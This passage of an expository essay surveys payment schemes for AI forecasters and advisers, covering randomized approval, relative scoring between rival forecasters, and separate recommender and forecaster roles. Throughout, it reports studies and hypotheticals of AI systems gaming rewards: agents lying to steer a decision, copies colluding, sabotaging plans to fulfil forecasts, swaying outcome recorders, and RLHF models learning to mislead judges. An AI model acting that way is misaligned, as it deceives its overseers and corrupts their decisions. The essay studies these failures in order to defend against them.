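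The approver's promise to follow the draw is also hard to believe. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a project manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers to get honest forecasts about both, which they call "simply not credible". The approver will be most tempted to repeat the draw when it picks a terrible plan, and a forecaster who expects her to do so has no reason to be careful about terrible plans. An automated process could make the promise more believable, provided she can't switch it off when she dislikes the result.

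The payments are rare and large, and they grow without limit as a plan's chance of being carried out approaches zero, so an approver with a fixed budget has to give every plan a minimum chance. If the most she can owe for a plan's forecast is 1 before dividing by that chance, and her budget is 50, no plan can have a chance below 2%. Chen, Kash and colleagues suggest giving every plan its minimum and the remaining probability to the best plan. In the example, A would get 98% and B 2%, which lowers the approver's expected outcome by only 0.08. The average payment to the forecasters is the same whatever chances she uses, so it gives her no reason to choose a different split. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance arrangement that moves the risk of a large payment to a third party.

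For an AI rewarded through training, the budget hardly matters, but the noise does. Suppose a developer runs trials to find out whether forecasting 80% or 90% for B earns more reward, and the true difference is 0.01. If B always goes ahead, the standard error of the measured difference falls to 0.01 after about 1,600 trials of each forecast. If B has a 10% chance of going ahead and the developer divides the score by that chance, reaching the same standard error takes about 140,000 trials of each.

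Subtracting a constant from every score before dividing by the chance that the plan is carried out removes most of the extra noise. If the developer subtracts 0.84, a typical score, about 16,000 trials are enough. Under executed-only scoring, such a constant changes a proposer's incentive to be chosen. When scores are divided by the chance, the constant doesn't affect that incentive, because it lowers the average pay by 0.84 whatever the chance is.

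Random approval also doesn't change which plans are profitable to propose, so a plan that is certain to fail still earns its proposer the full score. A proposer with no limit on submissions could submit dozens of hopeless plans with perfectly accurate forecasts and earn 1 on average for each. The approver would have to give each plan some chance of going ahead. She can avoid this by fixing the list of plans herself, or by subtracting enough from each score that new plans earn nothing, but then she no longer pays anyone to come up with plans.

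It also doesn't protect her from a proposer who values approval for its own sake. If a claim of 85% raises B's chance from 2% to 98%, it lowers the proposer's expected score by 0.0025, so a private benefit of only 0.0027 from being chosen makes the lie worthwhile. Here, raising the scale of the scores deters such lies again, because a larger score no longer makes being chosen more attractive.

### Agents trained on these scores

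In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested whether simple learning agents would behave as the theory predicts. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner gets some clues, picks an option and sees only that option's result.

The decision maker had to choose between two urns and wanted a red one. Each urn was either red, with two thirds red balls, or blue, with one third. Each agent privately drew a ball from one of the urns, saw its color and put it back. The agents then took turns revising a public forecast for both urns. The decision maker chose the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. He paid each agent for its improvement in accuracy, divided by the probability of choosing the urn he took.

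Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to make nearly perfect forecasts. They did as well as a single agent that saw every ball. The single agent needed more training steps as the number of balls grew, but the groups didn't. The groups still picked red urns less often than an ideal decision maker would have, because 10% of the choices were deliberate second choices.

Wang and Pfeiffer then let the decision maker always follow the highest forecast. In most runs, a single agent still learned to report honestly, even though it could have earned more by lying. In other runs, it learned to lower its forecast for the other urn after drawing a red ball. The decision maker then chose the urn the agent knew something about, so the agent could earn a reward for improving that urn's forecast. The expert lied in the same way about wind energy.

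The honest runs offer limited reassurance because the agents learned by small adjustments. A lie about the other urn raises the score only if it is big enough to change the decision, and a slightly smaller lie lowers it. Many agents therefore never reached a lie that raised their score, and the agents never learned to lower the other forecast after drawing a blue ball, which would have taken a bigger lie. A language model that can reason about the scoring rule could find such a lie without going through the smaller ones.

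With three agents and no randomness, the first agent learned to overstate both urns, and the other two corrected it. The final forecasts were as accurate as under random approval, but the first agent took most of the reward. A developer who checked only the quality of the decisions would not have noticed the problem.

These agents were very simple. Each had twelve adjustable numbers, drew its evidence from a fixed source, and could only report probabilities. None had a plan of its own or any way to argue for one, so the simulations support the arithmetic of randomized approval but don't test how well it resists persuasion. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a decision maker might be able to follow the best forecast every time if he scored forecasts against a proxy outcome, such as other agents' reports, that is available even for options he doesn't take.

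## Using two AI systems: rival forecasters, or one proposer and one forecaster

Randomized approval gets honest forecasts by sometimes carrying out a worse plan. An approver who wants to carry out the best plan every time can use two AI systems instead. She can ask both to forecast every plan and pay each for being more accurate than the other. Or she can have one recommend a plan in return for a share of the result and the other forecast how that plan will turn out.

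### Paying forecasters to beat each other

Hudson uses the example of a hospital's intensive care unit. Some of its patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would reduce to 20%. The unit asks an AI for both probabilities and then decides whether to give the care. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.91 on average for a patient without extra care and 0.84 for a patient with it. The AI therefore does best by claiming that more than 90% of these patients would die even with extra care. The unit then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that the claim was false.

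Hudson's solution is to ask at least two AIs and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others on the same plan. Under this relative scoring, forecaster $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(q_i, o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(q_j, o),$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasters, $q_i$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast for the plan that the approver carries out, and $o$ is the outcome. The score $s$ can be any strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike, such as the quadratic score.

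With two forecasters and the quadratic score, each one's own score averages $1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$, where $p$ is the plan's true chance of success. The part that depends only on the plan is the same for both, so it cancels, and forecaster 1 expects

$$(q_2 - p)^2 - (q_1 - p)^2.$$

Each forecaster's reward is its rival's squared error minus its own. Suppose the approver carries out plan A, one forecaster honestly said 50%, and its rival said 70%. The honest forecaster loses 0.16 if A succeeds and gains 0.24 if A fails, so it gains 0.04 on average. If both are honest, each expects 0 from either plan. Plan B's outcome is still easier to predict, but that now helps both equally, so neither has a reason to steer the approver toward B.

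### Believing the more favourable forecast

The forecasters may disagree, so the approver needs a rule for combining their forecasts. Under Hudson's main rule, the approver believes whichever forecast she likes better for each plan, and then chooses the plan that looks best.

Believing the less favourable forecast would be more cautious, but it works worse. Suppose she follows that rule and both forecasters say that A has a 10% chance of success. She chooses B, and both earn 0. If one of them corrects its forecast of A to 50%, she still believes the other's 10% and chooses B, so the correction earns nothing. If she instead believes the more favourable forecast, the same correction makes A look worth 100. She chooses A, and the honest forecaster earns $0.4^2 = 0.16$ from its rival's error.

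Exaggerating doesn't raise an AI's expected score under this rule either. In the previous section, the proposer of a plan with a 10% chance of 300 could win approval by claiming a 67% chance, and it earned 0.59 on average. Under relative scoring, the approver would still believe the claim, but the exaggerator would lose about 0.32 on average to a rival who said 10%.

### Why the best plan wins

Hudson assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The main theorem is that, with at least two forecasters, the approver chooses the best plan in every Nash equilibrium and every forecaster is honest about that plan.

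The proof first shows that everyone's average pay is zero in equilibrium. A forecaster who is honest about every plan can't do worse than its rivals on any of them, so it never expects less than zero. Since the payments always add up to zero, nobody can expect more than zero either.

Suppose that in some equilibrium a forecast makes a plan look better than A really is. The approver then chooses an exaggerated plan. At least one other forecaster can be honest about that plan without changing her choice, because she believes the most favourable forecast anyway. That forecaster would expect a payoff above zero, which contradicts the first step. So no plan looks better than A really is.

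The last possibility is that someone understates A. Another forecaster could then be honest about A, which would make A the best-looking plan. The approver would choose it, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero. So in equilibrium everyone is honest about A, and the approver chooses it.

Under Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem, a decision maker who uses a symmetric score can't always take the best option. The theorem covers a single expert, so it doesn't apply here.

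### Forecasts of the plans she rejects

The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts of B, because the approver never scores them. But the forecasters can't be very wrong about B. If one said 60%, the other could claim slightly more than 83.3%, making B look better than A, and earn about $0.2^2 - 0.033^2 = 0.039$. Working through all the possible forecasts shows that in equilibrium both must put B's chance between 76.7% and 83.3%.

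The limits are looser for worse plans. For the plan with a 10% chance of 300, any forecast up to 33.3% can survive. If a plan can't bring in more than 90, no forecast could make it look better than A, so the forecasters can say anything about it.

If the approver wants better forecasts of rejected plans, she can randomize a little. Under randomized approval with a single forecaster, she had to give every plan some chance of being carried out, including dangerous ones. Hudson proves that with relative scoring she only needs to randomize among plans she would accept if she knew the truth. For example, she could give A a 98% chance, B a 2% chance, and a plan that loses 1,000 no chance. In equilibrium she gets honest forecasts of both A and B. She doesn't have to divide the scores by these chances, so she doesn't need to know them exactly.

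Another rule makes honesty about every plan the only equilibrium without randomizing. The approver announces that she will carry out a plan the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. This works only if the forecasters agree when they are honest. Hudson points out that with even slight errors in the forecasts, the approver would choose plans almost at random.

### Averaging the forecasts

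An approver may not be willing to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson shows that with two forecasters she can average the forecasts instead, provided that her preferences satisfy a common consistency condition. (If she prefers one plan to another, she must also prefer a gamble on the first to the same gamble on the second.)

Averaging can fail with more than two forecasters. Suppose four of them all say that A has no chance and B has an 80% chance. If one changes its forecasts to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages make A look worth 50 and B worth 72. The approver still chooses B, so no forecaster can gain by being the only one to tell the truth about A. Three of them acting together could get A chosen and profit from the fourth one's error. The approver could instead pick one forecaster at random and follow its forecasts, which would give a single honest forecaster some chance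 of getting A chosen. In equilibrium they all favor A, so the approver chooses A whichever forecaster is picked.

### A long list of plans

The forecasts must also describe the plans in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant he would enjoy, a forecaster can still influence what he orders there. In Hudson's example, a forecaster steers the diner to a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal.

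More detail means more plans to compare, but the approver doesn't have to look at them all. She can split 1,000 plans into two halves, ask for forecasts of what will happen if she continues the search in each half, drop the half that looks worse, and repeat. After ten comparisons one plan is left. Hudson proves that forecasters still have no reason to mislead her, even though their early forecasts affect which questions she asks later. In principle she needs only one comparison, if she asks another AI to predict which plan she will end up with and then compares that plan with all the others taken together.

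### Why the rivals' scores have to be subtracted

Hudson also proves that any symmetric accuracy score that leads to the best choice and to honest forecasts of it must be a relative score of the form above, apart from an extra payment that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. The version published in 2025 covers scores that must work for any consistent preferences the approver might have.

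Any strictly proper score pays an honest forecaster more for some plans than for others. Another payment has to cancel the difference, and only another forecaster's score varies in the same way. Hudson concludes that AI systems are unlikely to acquire incentives for honesty by accident, which is reasonable for systems that developers train on accuracy but doesn't follow for every scheme. A common share of the result also removes the incentive to persuade, and it is outside the theorem because it treats good and bad outcomes differently.

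### The toy experiments

Hudson tested relative scoring with small neural networks, using eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly generated network set the true outcome probabilities. A simulated approver with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts, believed the more favourable one for each action, and usually chose an action that looked good to it. The training procedure accounted for how each forecast would affect the approver's choice, so it directly rewarded forecasters for steering the choice toward predictable actions.

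In the first experiment, Hudson trained some models only on their own accuracy and others against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. A third group used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model and score them against each other. To keep the comparison fair, Hudson applied dropout to all the models.

The models trained on accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions the approver chose, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the approver's utility stopped rising. Hudson explains that the effect reinforces itself, because the worse a model forecasts an action, the more training pushes it to steer the approver away from that action, which leaves the forecast uncorrected. With either form of relative scoring, accuracy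 rose both for the chosen actions and across all the actions, and the approver's utility kept rising. The differences from the models without relative scoring were statistically significant.

The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the approver. Hudson compared the same two forms of relative scoring with a treatment that removed the reward for influencing the choice, which resembles training only on historical data. Training against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Training on two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and raised the approver's utility more. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward, but not over training against an identical copy.

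Hudson suspects that the slightly different forecasts helped because the model with the more accurate forecast gained by getting its action chosen. If so, the model improved because it had an incentive to get plans chosen that its rival had misjudged. This incentive was useful in training, where the aim was to correct bad forecasts, but it is also how relative scoring can fail.

The results barely changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more forecasters. But this approver usually gave every action some chance of being chosen, while the main theorem is about an approver who always takes the action that looks best. The forecasters also couldn't propose plans or argue for them, so the experiments provide little evidence about persuasion by a capable language model.

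### When the forecasters know different things

A forecaster's selection gain under relative scoring depends on how wrong its rival is about each plan. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the other forecasts 50% for every plan. The informed forecaster expects 0 from A, because the rival's forecast for A is correct, and 0.09 from B. If it claims that B has an 83.4% chance of success, B looks slightly better than A, so the approver chooses B, the worse plan, and the forecaster expects to score about 0.089.

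Bad news is a more serious problem. Suppose one forecaster learns that A is certain to fail, while the other still says 50%. An approver who believes the more favourable forecast carries out A despite an accurate warning. The informed forecaster says 0% and earns 0.25, so it has no reason to stop her. If she instead averages the forecasts, saying 0% would make her switch to B, and the informed forecaster would earn nothing. It therefore says slightly more than 46%, just high enough for her to choose A, and earns about 0.04.

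Even a forecaster without special information may have a reason to misreport. Suppose that only forecaster 1 knows whether B's supplier is reliable. As before, B succeeds 96% of the time if the supplier is reliable and 32% of the time if not, or 80% overall. Forecaster 2 realizes that the approver will choose B only when forecaster 1 has good news about the supplier. An honest forecast of 80% would then lose 0.0256. A forecast of 83% would lose less and is still too low to get B chosen on its own. Here the approver still makes the right choice, but she can't treat forecaster 2's number as its honest estimate.

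Hudson regards this assumption of shared knowledge as the main theoretical gap and argues that it matters less when both forecasts come from the same model. The approver can also give both forecasters the same documents. But if the forecasters can do their own research, relative scoring gives each a reason to learn things its rival doesn't know.

### Copies that act together

If the two forecasters are copies of one model, and each realizes that the other will make the same forecast, each expects a relative score of exactly zero whatever it says. Honesty then earns a copy no more than lying would, just as under a flat fee. Relative scoring gives a copy a reason to be honest only if it treats the other copy's forecast as fixed.

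Colluding can't raise or lower two forecasters' total pay, because the total is always zero. But suppose both get a private benefit of 0.001 if the approver chooses B. If both claim that B has an 85% chance, she chooses B, their scores cancel, and they keep the benefit.

This agreement breaks down if each AI acts only in its own interest. Either one could go back to saying 80% and earn 0.0025 from the other, whose claim would still get B chosen. The other would then lose 0.0025 to gain 0.001, so it would stop lying too. Separately trained models might struggle to keep such an agreement, but copies of the same model may coordinate without one. Della Penna credits Hudson's competition with removing the incentive to influence the decision "under the paper's conditions", and lists collusion among the problems that designers of such payments still have to solve.

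Any payment for accuracy also gives a forecaster a reason to make its forecast come true. A forecaster able to sabotage A could forecast failure, cause it, and, under relative scoring, earn 0.25 from a rival who said 50%. The approver therefore has to keep forecasters from taking part in carrying out the plan.

Relative scoring also doesn't pay anyone to find good plans. A forecaster that improved plan A so that it brought in 300 instead of 200 would still expect zero if its rival knew about the improvement.

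### One system recommends and the other forecasts

If the approver can put a value on the result, she can split the work between two AIs instead. One, the recommender, names a plan and receives a share of the value the plan produces. The other, the forecaster, then predicts how the plan will turn out and is scored for accuracy after the approver carries it out. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the share rewards the best recommendation. The forecaster reports too late to affect the choice of plan, so an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule gives it a reason to be honest.

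The recommender's share of the outcome leads it to recommend A. The forecaster could expect a higher score on B, which is more predictable, but the approver has already chosen A, so the forecaster's best strategy is to forecast A honestly.

She now has the best plan and a full forecast of its risks, whereas she could reward a single adviser only for naming the plan and its average value.

The two systems don't need the same information, because the recommender's pay doesn't depend on the forecast and the forecaster's score doesn't depend on the recommender's information. A forecaster with no information would give a useless forecast, but the recommender would still choose A.

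### Why the recommendation comes first

If the forecasts came first, so that the recommender could use them, the forecaster could influence the choice. For example, it might report that A has a 47% chance of success, which would make A look worth 94. If the recommender believed this, it would recommend B, and the forecaster would earn 0.84 on average instead of 0.75.

If the recommender goes first, the forecaster can safely read its report. The approver can also sell the recommender shares at a rising price, so that the recommender reveals the average value it expects from its plan. The forecaster can then use that estimate in its own forecast.

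However, the forecaster's information can't improve the choice. Suppose the recommender honestly recommends A, but the forecaster has learned that A will fail. The forecaster predicts this, because an accurate forecast of failure earns 1. The approver then has to carry out a plan she expects to fail.

She will be tempted to switch to B. But if she scores the forecaster on B after switching, a forecaster who thinks A has a 50% chance can say 47% to move her to B, whose outcome is easier to predict. If she pays nothing after a switch, a forecaster who knows that A will fail can say 48% to keep her from switching, and still earn 0.77.

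She could give the forecaster a share of the result as well as its score. With a 1% share, it would still prefer B, from which it expects 0.96 for its share and 0.84 for its score, compared with 1.00 and 0.75 from A. With a share above 2.25%, it would prefer A. For plans that either succeed or fail, an honest forecaster's average score varies by at most 0.25, so a share $c$ limits the value she can lose in this way to $0.25/c$, which is 25 with a 1% share and 2.5 with a 10% share.

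The same calculation applies if the recommender and the forecaster are copies that care about their combined pay. With a 1% share, they expect 1.75 together from A and 1.80 from B, so the recommender would choose B. The approver can prevent this by raising the recommender's share above 2.25%. Under relative scoring, she can't stop copies from colluding by scaling up their pay, because their combined pay is always zero.

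### Several recommenders

The division works because a single recommender decides. If the proposers of A and B each recommend their own plan and only the one she follows gets a share, the winner-only problem returns, because B's proposer gains 0.96 by being chosen and so has a reason to persuade her.

She can't use the forecaster to settle the dispute either. If she asks it to forecast both plans and picks the one with the better forecast, its forecasts determine which plan she scores it on, so it has a reason to favor the more predictable one.

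She can let the proposers submit plans and ask a separate recommender, which has no plan of its own, to choose among them. If the proposers receive a common share, B's proposer loses 0.04 when she carries out B instead of A, so it has no reason to mislead the recommender. The forecaster reports last, and only on the chosen plan. The proposers can still free-ride on each other's work.

### Choosing between the two arrangements

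| | Relative scoring | Recommender and forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver can aim for | Any consistent ranking of forecasts | The highest average value |
| Does she have to value the result? | No | Yes |
| Do the systems have to know the same things? | Yes | No |
| Forecasts of rejected plans | Roughly accurate for plans that are nearly as good | No reward for accuracy |
| Reward for finding a better plan | None | A share of the improvement |
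| Average total payment for plan A | 0 | 1.75 with a 1% share |

Relative scoring can handle some preferences that no way of paying a recommender can. One example is the approver who wanted the highest average outcome among plans with at most a 25% chance of bringing in nothing. Two equally informed forecasters, scored relative to each other, would give her an honest forecast of the plan that best fits that preference.

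Splitting the work between a recommender and a forecaster is more robust when the two systems know different things, which seems likely if they do any of their own research. The split also gives the recommender a reason to do that research. In the earlier example, finding out whether A would succeed raised the value of a 1% share by 0.48. Under relative scoring, a forecaster that made the same discovery could gain by not revealing it.

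The hospital could use either arrangement. If it only wants to save lives, it can easily measure the result, so it could pay a recommender for each patient who survives and ask a forecaster for the risks. If it also has to weigh the patient's pain or the other patients who need the bed, the result is much harder to put a single number on. Relative scoring would let the doctors weigh these things themselves, as long as both forecasters had seen the same medical records.

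## Judging plans in advance or results afterwards

Doctors who compare forecasts judge them before treatment, while a hospital that pays a recommender by results judges the outcome afterwards. Either way, an AI that earns more from a favorable judgment has a reason to influence it. In an online discussion of relative scoring, Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld, the first author of *Decision Scoring Rules*, disagreed about which kind of judgment is safer to rely on.

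### One outcome to rate, or many to compare

Hudson argued mainly that relative scoring never needs a measure of what the approver values. If the approver could write down such a measure correctly, Hudson said, she could skip the forecasters and train an AI to maximize it.

Oesterheld replied that she doesn't have to write one down to pay a share either, because she only has to rate the outcome that occurred. If plan A earns 200 and pollutes the river, she can decide that the whole result is worth 70 to her.

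Choosing between forecasts takes more judgment than rating a single result, and Oesterheld suspected that it was much harder. If a plan involves ten things that can each go right or wrong, it has 1,024 possible results, and the approver has to weigh them all for every plan before she can choose between their forecasts.

Hudson answered that a person choosing among several forecasts isn't pushing toward anything in particular, so they have no special tendency to pick the plan whose faults they overlook. An AI that maximizes a written measure does have that tendency, because it looks for plans that score well, including those that score well only because the measure leaves out the river. Hudson added that this holds only if the forecasts reveal what the AI knows, and getting them to do so is an unsolved problem.

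Oesterheld accepted for the sake of argument that it is safer for the approver to see forecasts and choose, but pointed out that she can also do this when paying a share of the outcome. She can ask a single adviser to forecast every plan, choose the one she likes best, and later pay the adviser according to her rating of the result. That seems right, but a share gives the adviser no reason to forecast the risks accurately, whereas relative scoring would do so for the plan she chooses.

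### Accurate forecasts that mislead

Oesterheld also worried that judging forecasts gives an AI more reason to deceive, because it gains by finding plans whose forecasts look good. Oesterheld thought people judge a single result much better than a long list of probabilities.

Even accurate forecasts can mislead the approver. Suppose plan D has a 99.2% chance of bringing in 110 and a 0.8% chance of losing 2,000. It is worth about 93 on average, less than A or B. An approver who treats 0.8% as "practically never" will value D at about 110 and choose it over A.

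Hudson's two forecasters gain nothing from this mistake, because both forecast D correctly and score zero. But something has to propose plan D, and Hudson suggests using such forecasts to train a system that generates actions. Since only one action can go ahead, a reward model (a model that scores a system's output during training) would evaluate the forecast outcomes of the actions not taken. Hudson focuses there on making the forecasts accurate, but even with perfect forecasts, the generator would get more reward for plans like D if the reward model shared the approver's blind spot.

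A proposer with a 1% share of gains and losses expects 0.93 from D and 1.00 from A, so it prefers A. If it doesn't share the losses, it expects 1.09 from D. But a proposer that has to learn this from results may need many trials. There is a 45% chance that 100 trials of D produce no loss, and D looks better than A until the first loss.

### Persuading whoever records the result

A share depends on a plan's recorded value, which may differ from its real value. Suppose the approver's staff decide whether a finished plan counts as a success, and the adviser can talk them into counting some of B's failures as successes. Once B's recorded success rate exceeds 83.3%, an adviser with a 1% share earns more from B than from A.

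B's proposer had to convince the approver of that same figure to win the contract. When proposers are paid a share of the outcome, they gain by persuading the person who records the result instead of the person who chooses the plan.

An adviser who could inflate every plan's recorded success rate equally would still recommend A, because five extra percentage points add 0.10 to its share of A and only 0.06 to its share of B. The problem arises when some plans' results are easier to inflate than others'.

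Recorders have an advantage over approvers because they judge something that has already happened. The amount of money in a bank account is hard to dispute. A result that combines a factory's earnings with the state of a river is easier to dispute, and the adviser may have written the progress reports that the recorder reads. If the approver rates the result herself, as Oesterheld suggests, the adviser has to persuade her, and she may already want to believe that she chose well.

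Della Penna gives the example of a company that hires an AI provider to migrate a production system. The company could have one language model read the providers' reports, choose a provider, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment. That model would then have the winner's sales pitch in front of it when it judged the work. Della Penna would let the pitch influence who gets the job, "but it must not write its own answer key". The judge should rely on hidden tests, execution logs, the customer's acceptance or later audits. Using a second model as the judge doesn't help if it receives a summary the provider wrote.

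### How much influence honest advice can withstand

In a result from July 2026, Della Penna works out how much influence over the record an adviser can have before honesty stops paying. Advice stays honest as long as

$$\gamma > b + 2L\varepsilon.$$

- $\gamma$, the margin, is the least that dishonest advice costs the adviser in expected pay when the record is impartial.
- $b$ is the most that the adviser could gain privately by changing the approver's decision, for example because it values being chosen.
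- $L$ measures how strongly pay depends on the recorded result. It can be the gap between the highest and lowest payments that a single report can earn.
- $\varepsilon$ is how far the record can depart from an impartial one. If an impartial recorder would mark B a success 80% of the time and the actual recorder does so 85% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05.

The factor of 2 accounts for a record that can err both against the honest report and in favor of the dishonest one. Suppose an adviser calls a fair coin flip and scores 1 if the record matches the call. With an impartial recorder, heads and tails both score 0.50 on average. If calling heads makes the recorder write "heads" 55% of the time, that call scores 0.05 more. If the recorder writes "heads" 55% of the time whatever the adviser says, heads scores 0.55 and tails scores 0.45, a difference of 0.10. In this last case the adviser doesn't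 influence anyone and only has to know which way the recorder leans.

Now take an adviser with a 1% share who can recommend A or B. Recommending B costs it 0.04. Its share of A pays either 2.00 or nothing, so $L$ is 2.00. Even if the adviser has no private interest, the condition requires $0.04 > 4\varepsilon$, so the record has to be accurate to within one percentage point. (For these two plans alone the exact limit is 1.25 points, because the share of B varies less than the share of A.)

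A 10% share raises the margin to 0.40 and $L$ to 20, so the limit on the record's error stays at one point and the larger share helps only against $b$. If the record can be off by half a point, the original margin available to outweigh $b$ falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Guaranteeing honesty from an adviser who gains 0.05 from B's selection then takes a share above 2.5%. If the record can be off by a full point, no share is large enough.

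The condition guarantees honesty, but an adviser may still be honest when the condition doesn't hold. Della Penna uses the coin to show that no weaker condition of this form would guarantee honesty.

The approver can reduce her exposure by settling a randomly chosen fraction $a$ of results with a careful audit that the adviser can't influence. The effective error in the record then falls to $(1-a)\varepsilon$. If the ordinary record can be off by two points, the error could be worth 0.08 to the adviser, twice the margin, so she has to audit more than half of the results. The choice of which results to audit can't depend on the adviser's report, or the adviser would mislead her only where an audit was unlikely.

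Della Penna also explains how to measure a report's influence when the approver has no impartial record for comparison. The same judge assesses the same result again with another report in place of the adviser's, and the approver sees how much the verdict changes. This can reveal a large influence. But Della Penna warns that when results can take many forms, testing from the outside can't certify that an influence is small, and an adviser choosing between A and B needs only a small one.

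### Tampering with an accuracy score

An accuracy score also depends on the record, but the forecaster's gain from tampering varies with the odds. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who says 50% receives 0.75 whether the record shows success or failure, so it gains only if it changes both the record and the forecast. If it raises A's recorded chance of success from 50% to 55% and forecasts 55%, its expected score rises by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Della Penna proves that at even odds, the gain from shifting the chance by $\varepsilon$ in this way is exactly $\varepsilon^2$.

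At other odds the gain is larger. If a plan succeeds with probability $p$, raising its recorded chance by $\varepsilon$ and forecasting accordingly gains

$$(2p - 1)\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2.$$

The table compares this with a share scaled to pay 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that the most either scheme can pay is 1.

| True chance of success | Recorded chance | Gain from the share | Gain from the quadratic score |
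|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (plan A) | 55% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 80% (plan B) | 85% | 0.05 | 0.0325 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 10% | 5% | −0.05 | 0.0425 |

A proposer paid a share of the outcome gains from making the record look better, in proportion to how much it shifts. A proposer scored on forecasts gains from making the record more predictable, so one who forecasts that success is unlikely gains by making it look even less likely. When success and failure are about equally likely, the score is much harder to exploit than the share, but when a plan is nearly sure to succeed, the two are almost equally easy to exploit.

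Neither scheme corrects for a biased recorder. If the recorder marks B a success 85% of the time whatever anyone says, the best forecast of the record is 85%, which makes B look worth 102. An adviser paid a 1% share would expect 1.02 from B and recommend it. The approver ends up with B under both schemes.

### How a model could learn to steer decisions

So far we have assumed that the AI knows the rules and maximizes its pay. A trained model may not behave this way. Ordinary training on past events adjusts the model's forecasts toward results that are already fixed, so the model is never rewarded for changing what happened.

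Hudson lists four ways in which a model might come to steer decisions anyway:

- It might contain a search process, either by design or because training produced one, that compares possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- Something other than step-by-step adjustment might select for steering. Developers might keep the best-scoring of many models, for example, or customers might abandon the others.
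- A model trained only on historical data might carry its habits into a job where it knows that its forecasts affect the outcome.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradual adjustment at all.

Hudson offers these as possibilities, not findings. Some o3 checkpoints broke a promise when they believed their grader rewarded breaking it. This is some evidence for the search process, since they seem to have acted on a belief about what would score well.

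A developer might also give a forecaster a more direct incentive to steer the approver, by training it with reinforcement learning while she acts on its forecasts. The score would arrive after her decision, so training would strengthen any forecasts that preceded a high score, including those that scored well by steering her toward a predictable plan. Hudson's toy experiments gave the forecasters a similarly direct incentive.

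### Forecasting events that the model can't affect

Developers already train language models on accuracy scores. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, to forecast real events using only information from before they happened. Once an event's outcome was known, a proper scoring rule set the reward. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by half. It outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

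*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar experiment with about 100,000 past questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. The best system combined seven training runs and had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. It also made $52 in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, a return of 10%.

As in Hanson's examples of betting markets, the forecasts in these experiments didn't decide anything, so the results don't test executed-only scoring.

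Details of training can also break the theory's guarantees. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with the scoring rule as its only reward. It left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, because the penalty would have made the model trade accuracy for similarity. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds a reward for correctly formatted answers, which doesn't change the best forecast. But its version with a logarithmic score puts a floor under the probabilities, so the score is no longer exactly proper.

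The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single realized outcome can lead it to rationalize that outcome in its reasoning. This matters to an approver who also reads the reasoning, because an accuracy score rewards only the forecast. The survey also recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training, because a model may have seen the answers to older questions in its original training data.

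### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and careful experiment in which the reward comes from a judge's opinion. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgments. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for being right.

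Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely improved. The judges also got worse at spotting mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong outputs the judges accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
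| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests a judge was likely to try.

In the programming task, the reward came from the two easiest tests in the benchmark rather than from an opinion, which makes it more like a share of a badly recorded result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task, and their mistakes misled the judges far less often. Rewarding results therefore seems to help only as far as the record reflects the actual result.

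These models were small. Current models are far more capable, which could make them better at the tasks or better at misleading the judges, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou's experiment comes closer to a contest between rival proposers. They showed 20 simulated customers two versions of a sales pitch, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred and discarded the other. This is nearly a pure selection bonus, because the reward didn't depend on whether the product suited the customer. They used the same method for election statements and social media posts.

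Harmful behavior increased in nine of ten cases, but the increases in the sales task were small in absolute terms. El and Zou's headline figures, a 6.3% rise in sales and a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, also come from two different training methods applied to the same model. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise under the other method was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

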